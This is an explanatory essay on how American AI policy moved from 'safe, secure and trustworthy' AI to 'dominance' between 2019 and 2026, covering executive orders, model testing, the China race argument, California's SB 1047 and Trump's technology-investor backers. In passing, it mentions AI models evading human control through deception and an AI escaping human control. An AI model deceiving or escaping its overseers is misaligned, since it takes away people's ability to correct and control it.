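# The shift from safety to dominance in American AI policy

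## What changed in official language, and what the words mean

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States government changed the stated aim of its artificial intelligence (AI) policy. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed agencies across the federal government on managing AI's risks and drawing on its benefits. Its aim was in its title, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It set a new national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and directed officials to undo whatever in Biden's program conflicted with that policy.

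Since 2020, the federal government had used "trustworthy" to describe AI that is reliable, secure, fair, explainable and accountable. "Dominance" means American primacy in AI, though the people who use the word disagree about whether that means having better technology, holding a larger share of the world market, or keeping both from rivals.

The two presidents' stated aims overlapped. Biden also wanted the United States to lead, and wrote that the speed of AI progress compelled it to. He counted safeguards, and persuading other countries to adopt them, as part of leading. Trump named human flourishing as one of the purposes of dominance. They differed more in what they treated as the problem. The opening paragraph of Biden's order lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. In Trump's order, which is about two pages long compared with Biden's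 thirty-six, the only problems are "ideological bias", "engineered social agendas" and the government's own earlier policies, and AI itself is not presented as a source of danger.

### What an executive order does

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress. An order has legal force only when the president is using a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14179, which is often credited with the rescission, came three days later and addressed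 actions already taken under Biden's order.

Biden's 2023 executive order directed more than 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024), *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to bring two memoranda into line with the policy, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Officials therefore had to judge existing work against the sentence about dominance.

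### One test, three descriptions

Choosing what to measure policy against is a large part of what communication scholars call framing. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes Robert Entman's definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character and its remedy. A frame can do this without containing any false statements.

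Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few weeks before launch, government specialists try to make it break into computer systems. They tell the company what they found, and the company fixes what it can. People in Washington have described this kind of test in at least three ways.

| The test as | Problem | Danger | Remedy |
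|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public | Companies release systems that no outsider has checked | A product harms the people who use it or live with its effects | Test before release, and hold back a model that fails |
| Protecting the nation | Hostile states and criminals could exploit the model | Attacks on banks, hospitals and military networks | Test in secret, and give defenders a head start |
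| Delaying American firms | Officials stand between a company and its customers | A Chinese competitor catches up during the wait | Shorten the test, make it optional or drop it |

Presidents have used all three descriptions. Biden's order called for evaluations to find and reduce the risks of AI systems before anyone put them to use. Trump used the other two descriptions within two weeks of each other. He was due to sign an order on May 21, 2026 setting up government access to new models, but called off the ceremony because, he said, he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed a narrower version, Executive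 Order 14409, and justified it by national security and, again, "our global AI dominance".

The framing of the test affected its design. Under the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A model with ordinary hacking ability is not covered, even if its use harms job applicants or patients. Trump also added a clause that rules out reading the scheme as a mandatory license. A test meant mainly to protect consumers would have differed on nearly all of these points.

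### Three things called AI safety

Researchers mostly agree that "AI safety" means work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. In Washington, people use the term for at least three projects, which have different supporters and require different expertise.

One project is preventing catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI. Biden's order spells out this risk in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to mount powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control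 through deception. The people who work on this are mostly AI researchers and national security specialists, and most of the harm they worry about has not happened yet.

Preventing everyday harm is a different job, concerned with AI systems that screen out qualified job applicants because of their race, misjudge patients or expose private data. Biden's order covers hiring, housing and healthcare under equity and civil rights, and fraud and privacy under consumer protection. Advocates can point to existing victims and existing laws, and much of what they ask for is enforcement of those laws.

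The remaining project is limiting false or offensive output, which covers both what a chatbot will say and what people can pass off as real. Biden's opening list of harms includes disinformation, and he promised methods for labeling AI-generated content. This work raises questions about speech that the other two projects mostly avoid, because somebody has to decide what is false or offensive. Trump was targeting this work when he called in 2025 for AI "free from ideological bias". He followed up that July with an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, one of three orders that accompanied his administration's AI plan, according to a summary by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025).

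Biden's order mixed the three projects together, sometimes within a sentence. Its definition of "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" alongside unforeseen behavior and the risk of misuse. This had some technical justification, because a company can use the same kind of training to make a model refuse to give a pathogen recipe and refuse to write an ethnic joke, and the same team may well do both. But much of the later quarrel comes from treating the three projects as one. Someone who thought that technology companies were censoring conservatives had a reason to oppose "AI safety" as a whole, including the part about biological weapons, while researchers worried about biological weapons ended up defending speech policies they had never asked for.

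The Congressional Research Service described Trump's June 2026 order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The vocabulary did change, since the word "safety" does not appear in the June order. But the contrast overstates the change in substance, because Biden's order had "secure" in its title and included cyberattacks in its definitions. In this respect, Trump kept part of what Biden had called safety and dropped the rest.

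### People

Trump was president both when the White House issued its first AI orders, in 2019 and 2020, and when it adopted the language of dominance. In September 2026 his vice president, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or "AI czar". He had left that post by the spring of 2026, but he reportedly raised the concerns that stopped the May signing, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, shared responsibility for the 2025 action plan. Scott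 Bessent is secretary of the Treasury, one of the departments that Trump put in charge of designing the model reviews. The central figure in Congress is Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

Outside government, Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House and now a broadcaster, speaks for conservatives who distrust the AI companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

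### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- **February 2019:** Trump signs an order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
- **December 2020:** Trump signs an order on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 20 and 23, 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's order, then signs Executive Order 14179.
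- **February 2025:** Vance speaks at an international AI summit in Paris.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic insists that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responds by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
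- **April 2026:** Anthropic unveils Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first refuses to release it to the public.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409. The same month the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, and the company takes both offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).
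- **August 2026:** The White House completes its framework for voluntary review. It had still not published the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **September 2026:** Trump calls the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, in a post that CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* covered. On September 29 he orders agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".
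- **October 4, 2026:** Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.
- **December 4, 2026:** Trump says of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care is in order, in remarks that Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

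The September renaming shows that a president can change the official word for a technology without changing what the government does about it. Trump signed the order hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, called to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Six weeks later, the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, briefed reporters on a failure that had grounded every flight in the country. When one asked whether AI might be responsible, Mullin stopped to say that "we call it 'SI' around here", according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). Yet Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

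It is unclear how much the move from safety to dominance changed policy. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, but the Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks Trump assigned to agencies in June 2026 resemble ones Biden assigned in 2023.

Trump's election explains when the change happened, but not why safety had become something to campaign against, or why some of the change began outside government and before he returned to office. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that faith in technology as the answer to social problems generally grew stronger after the release of ChatGPT, which came almost a year before Biden signed his order.

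## How both parties came to treat AI as a contest with China

Officials in both parties had been describing AI as a contest with foreign rivals, above all China, for about six years when Trump made dominance the national goal in January 2025. They rarely questioned that description, though they disagreed about how to compete.

The policy sentence in Trump's 2025 AI order repeats much of the wording of his 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019). The 2019 order aimed to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI, and the 2025 order keeps both verbs but replaces leadership with "dominance". Trump did not name China in 2019, but he wanted to protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", and gave officials 120 days to plan how, in secret if necessary. He also wanted to "reduce barriers to the safe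 testing and deployment" of AI, which still treated safety and deregulation as compatible. Little of this was partisan. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) cites research by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who found that the Obama administration and the first Trump administration both took a "light touch" approach to AI and put growth first.

In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Companies need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and chips are much easier to keep from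 a rival than software, which anyone can copy.

In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which members of both parties had voted for. It provided $52 billion for making and researching semiconductors in the United States, and companies that took the money were barred from making certain investments in China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this was more than the cost, adjusted for inflation, of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

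Sullivan made that comparison in a speech on September 16, 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). In the same speech he abandoned the "sliding scale" approach, under which, he said, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. That approach allowed China to buy better chips every few years, as long as Americans had better ones still. Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He did not say this about AI models, but a country short of advanced chips will have trouble training advanced models.

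His hosts were the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Four days earlier it had published its first report, which warned that the United States could lose a technology competition with China (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2022). Nadia Schadlow, an adviser to the think tank and a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, called China America's "most capable technology peer, and most threatening military rival". Biden's adviser was addressing people who already agreed with him, some of them Republicans.

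Three weeks after the speech, on October 7, the Commerce Department put the new aim into practice by requiring companies to get a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. This, too, built on Trump's work. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), his administration began restricting chip exports in 2020, and Biden's expanded the restrictions four times. The paper lists chip controls among the largest areas of continuity between the two presidents.

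In May 2024, two Democratic and two Republican senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, a figure from Schmidt's commission, and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees.

### Safety as part of leading

Biden added competition with China to his AI safety program in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on October 24, 2024. If the government did not act with "responsible speed", he wrote, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He made recruiting skilled AI workers from abroad a national security priority. He also told officials to speed up permits for data centers and the power plants to run them, and to find where foreign governments could disrupt the AI supply chain. The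 Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* described the memorandum as an effort to maintain any advantage over China and other nations. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took it as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing "the global AI race".

In this plan, safety work was supposed to help the United States stay ahead. Biden wrote that Americans had led the world in developing many earlier technologies, along with the tests and standards that allowed them to spread. He concluded that building the means to test AI would be "essential" to "preserving United States AI leadership". Testing would be voluntary, with the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department as the companies' main point of contact. Biden told the department to lead tests of whether frontier models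 could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and of how far they could act on their own.

Safety would become an obstacle to American leadership if just one step in this argument failed. If government specialists spent six weeks testing a new model, the test would help American leadership if it found a flaw that would have driven away foreign customers, but it would set the United States back six weeks if it found nothing and a Chinese company released a similar model in the meantime. Which outcome is more common is a factual question, and Biden answered it by analogy to other technologies. A reader who accepted everything he wrote about competitors, immigration and data centers, but decided that testing mostly causes delay, could end up close to Trump's position of January 2025.

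Biden also had reasons for safety that were unrelated to rivals. He wrote that AI could facilitate human rights abuses, and that badly protected systems could do harm even if nobody intended it. But by defending safeguards as a way to win, he invited people to ask whether they actually helped to do so.

### The Manhattan Project recommendation

On November 19, 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match or beat people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center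 companies. The secretary of defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders manufacturers must fill first.

All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report, according to the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). The report was current as of October 11, before the election, so they were not responding to the result.

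The full report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) contains the commissioners' evidence on AI and describes China as a determined competitor that was mostly behind. The commissioners judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders had told the *New York Times* that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had put the gap at two years or more. Some analysts thought that, by certain measures, two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by June 2024, more than a year after its release.

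China was also catching up in some respects. The share of the world's elite AI researchers working there rose from less than 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. By one estimate, the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. The commissioners also cited a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. They warned that the data were old and covered only unclassified purchases.

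None of this is evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The commissioners mentioned AGI only in the recommendation, where they defined it in two incompatible ways, as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans and as AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task". AI that meets the first definition could arrive years before AI that meets the second, so a program meant to build AGI first needs one of them as its goal.

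Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025). He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. He was arguing for acting without evidence, which can be reasonable when the possible loss is large enough, but the same argument applies equally well to the possibility that people will lose control of AGI. When Axios asked about that possibility, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but left them for later conversations, and said that most people would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

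### Does a race call for fewer rules?

The commissioners wanted government contracts for their AGI program, and did not ask Congress to deregulate AI companies. Another commissioner, Randall Schriver, told Axios that the new Trump administration was not "completely allergic to regulations". It takes a further argument to get from a race to deregulation:

1. The United States and China are in a race to build the most advanced AI.
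2. The race has a finish line, or at least a point at which a lead becomes decisive.
3. Rules slow American developers down.
4. The lead is worth the added risk of having fewer rules.

People who make this argument usually focus on China's ambitions, the best-documented part of it. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The commission also described Chinese research on using AI to find targets, control drones and speed up decisions in battle.

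Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, have been the best-known critics of the race idea. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes governments suspicious of each other and less willing to cooperate. In a real race, developers would be tempted to neglect safety, and any winner might hold a dangerous amount of power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence for the popular claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that Americans who acted on the claim might make it true.

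The critics and their opponents are partly talking about different races. China's government has said publicly that it wants to lead in AI, and its army is buying the technology. That is good evidence of industrial and military competition, but only weak evidence of a crash program to build AGI. Published plans would not reveal a secret program, but the burden of proof should be on those who want to give up safeguards because of one.

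There is also some evidence that the two governments worry about similar things. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of AI risk except privacy. Both countries signed a declaration on AI's dangers at a 2023 summit in Britain, and they later agreed that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commission, however, called China's part in safety talks "surface-level" and noted that China had not supported an American-led declaration on military AI. Official statements are easy to make, so this agreement does not show what either government would give up for safety, but it is evidence against the assumption that China would simply ignore the risks.

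It is harder to say what would count as winning. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union and 19 years before China. An AI race would be different only if the winner could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The usual suggestion is that AI could take over AI research, so that whoever has the best system improves it fastest and the gap keeps growing. If that is right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. If AI progress is more like progress in chips or electricity, the country that comes second gets most of the benefits a little later, and how widely each country uses the technology matters more than who had it first.

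Some rules do slow developers down, such as a required waiting period before a model's release. But the argument holds only if American rules slow American companies enough to change who wins, and China had strict rules of its own. Chinese companies had to submit their models to a government security review and test them with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. They also had to submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The commission thought this censorship might hold Chinese AI back. That supports the idea that rules can hold developers back, but it also means that the United States could regulate its developers to some extent without giving China an advantage.

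Not everyone who believed in the race with China wanted fewer rules. The October 2022 chip controls restricted American companies and cost them sales. Officials accepted this because they thought the controls would slow China more than they slowed the United States. The race can therefore justify regulation as easily as deregulation, depending on which country a rule is expected to slow more.

Whether the lead is worth the risk depends on which danger people fear. Kuiken's answer is sensible if they fear that a hostile government will use powerful AI against other countries, because then it matters very much who gets it first. It matters much less if the fear is that nobody will be able to control the system, since an American AI that escapes human control is not obviously better than a Chinese one. In that case, cutting safety work to win would make the disaster more likely without changing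 who suffers from it.

A long lead can also leave time for caution. In 2024 the commission cited estimates that Chinese models were one to two years behind, and a six-week test would use up little of a lead that long. The case for skipping the test gets stronger as the gap narrows, and within three months of the commission's report the Chinese company DeepSeek had convinced many people in Washington that the gap was much smaller than they had thought.

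## The 2024 campaign and the technology investors who backed Trump

Trump had been promising to cancel Biden's AI order for more than a year before DeepSeek's success gave opponents of AI regulation a new argument. He made the pledge at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) described the speech as meandering. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, Trump promised to cancel the order and to forbid anyone to use AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". He did not mention China or the cost to companies in the pledge.

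Most of Biden's order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, which were hard to campaign against. The part most open to attack required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything. But Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over private companies, so his critics could say that he had declared AI an emergency.

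Criticism began almost at once. On November 14, 2023, the foundation of the conservative group Americans for Prosperity (2024) asked for government records on the decision, and in January it sued to get them, arguing that AI is "a reality, not an emergency". Axios (2023) reported that at a hearing on December 13, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, attacked Biden for using the law's emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for making chips. By late January, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the reporting requirement, according to a Politico report excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

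The policy analyst Adam Thierer blamed Biden for the partisan turn. He said in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". That is only partly convincing, since two Republican senators still put their names to Schumer's AI roadmap in May 2024. But because Biden acted without Congress, Republicans could promise to repeal his order without passing a law.

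The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform on July 8, 2024. The AI plank has two sentences. In the first, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous and accused of holding back innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, they said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank includes separate complaints about business and ideology, and does not mention China or dominance. Elsewhere in the platform, Republicans promised to make America "dominant" in energy.

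A week later The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a possible replacement. The draft order, which had a section titled "Make America First in AI", called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said the document did not represent its official position, and the campaign said only that nothing was official unless it came from Trump or his authorized staff. The draft would have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries, so the Trump allies who wrote it objected less to evaluation than to who would be in charge.

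### What the investors wanted

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. Andreessen had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, according to the podcast episode *Big Tech's Big Bet on Trump*. On July 5, 2024, three days before the Republican platform, they published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), in which they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they named "Little Tech". They promised to back politicians who supported startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party.

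They argued mainly against regulatory capture, writing that large companies start small, fight their way up and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by asking for rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Vance later made a similar argument about incumbents in his Paris speech. The argument has some force, because a million-dollar safety audit is trivial for Google but could put a company with ten employees out of business. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to the largest developers, as Biden's reporting requirement did.

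AI was one of six complaints on their list, and they gave it a single line, saying that agencies were getting approval to treat AI as they had treated blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency. The other complaints were about:

- investigations and prosecutions of blockchain companies
- pressure on banks to drop startups that officials disliked
- regulators who stopped big companies from buying startups
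- military and intelligence contracts that favored established suppliers
- a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold

The merger complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of the agenda, but it makes sense for a venture capital firm, which often gets its money back by selling a startup to a larger company. A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that the investors were really fighting a Federal Trade Commission that pursued companies for making false claims about AI.

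Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast on July 16. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen called Biden's tax proposal "the final straw". Biden's Treasury wanted to tax the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million at 25 percent a year. Andreessen said that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax, and that it would end venture capital. The two investors also accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry through repeated enforcement cases. Hetzner noted that they left out the reasons for the scrutiny, including the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Andreessen also warned that Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to comply.

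### What Biden's officials told Andreessen

Andreessen and Horowitz had gone to Washington in May 2024 to raise their concerns about AI with White House staff. They have given several differing accounts of what they heard. In the July podcast, Andreessen said he had warned officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its uses, could mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said an official replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same with AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz describing the White House as convinced that startups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models".

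Horowitz had described a forecast, but after the election Andreessen said officials had described a plan. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they had said there would be two or three AI companies and "we're just gonna control them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had said "don't fund AI startups". TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew how the other people in the meeting remembered it, and that Andreessen had been arguing against AI regulation since June 2023, before the order existed. It also reported that Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's meetings.

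Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, responded in March 2025 on Ezra Klein's podcast, in an episode called *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He did not flatly deny the story, but said that he had met Andreessen once, that they had talked about startups and competition, and that the administration's record showed it wanted plenty of both. Biden's order had a long section on competition, and his budget office told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors. In July 2024 officials also concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Buchanan also rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said the leading AI companies had not known that the reporting requirement was coming and "weren't all thrilled about it".

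Buchanan also said that the cost of training frontier models was pushing the industry toward large companies, and that the administration had worked against this. That is close to Horowitz's version from July. Most likely, officials predicted, perhaps bluntly, that a few firms would dominate AI, and startup investors took this as a statement of policy. Someone in the room may have gone further, but Biden never published a rule that kept startups out of AI. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sacks promoted a clip of Andreessen telling the story and said that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group.

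Some of the investors' anger was about access. They had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, but not Biden himself, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Jason Calacanis, a fellow investor, later explained Silicon Valley's hostility by saying that "Biden didn't return their calls". This lack of access helps to explain why they felt so strongly about an order that required almost nothing of the companies they funded. Techdirt, a technology site hostile to the investors, treats it as proof that policy never mattered to them, but that goes too far, since people usually want meetings in order to change policy.

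### California's SB 1047

During the same months, investors were fighting a California bill that would have required much more of developers. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon.

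Andreessen Horowitz and another startup investor, Y Combinator, opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Few startups spend $100 million on training a model, so the investors argued that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. Many startups build on open-weight models that large companies give away. If Meta could be sued over what strangers did with its models, it might stop publishing them, and startups would lose the models they build on.

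Opinion on the bill crossed party lines. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Fortune (2024) reported that Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried about how much it had split AI researchers. But investors and the largest AI companies, which *The Little Tech Agenda* casts as natural enemies, fought the safety bill together.

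The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or for important decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. The investors agreed that rules should depend on how models are used. But they had asked the government to leave small developers alone, and Newsom's reasoning could lead to rules for them too.

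### From donations to jobs

In June 2024, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that raised $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). Trump had been nearly $100 million behind Biden at the end of March but entered July with $285 million to Biden's $240 million. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee and $844,600 to a joint fund for the campaign and the party, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Horowitz had also backed Trump, but *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024) reported that in October he told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to the campaign of Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

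Musk spent far more than any of them. He put more than $250 million into the election, most of it through America PAC, a political committee he founded. He was also the most prominent businessman to support SB 1047, so the largest donor disagreed with Andreessen about whether the government should require safety measures.

After the election, Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida club, Mar-a-Lago, according to The Free Press. In December 2024 Trump named Sacks his adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency, so one adviser covered two of the investors' main grievances. He chose Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, as a senior policy adviser on AI. Fortune (2025) credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing the AI action plan. Trump also picked Michael Kratsios to run the White House science office. Kratsios had once worked for the investor Peter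 Thiel, but he did not owe his appointment to the 2024 donors, since he had already been chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term.

### Who moved first

Trump pledged the repeal six months before the Sacks fundraiser and seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, which counts against the explanation that donors bought it. The two investors had dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club around the time the party adopted its platform, and Techdirt asserts that he rewrote part of it afterwards. But in the podcast Andreessen said only that they had "confirmed" the AI plank with Trump, and its main promise predated the dinner. The donors could at most have affected the wording. They had much more influence on the new policy, because Trump chose people from their circle to write it.

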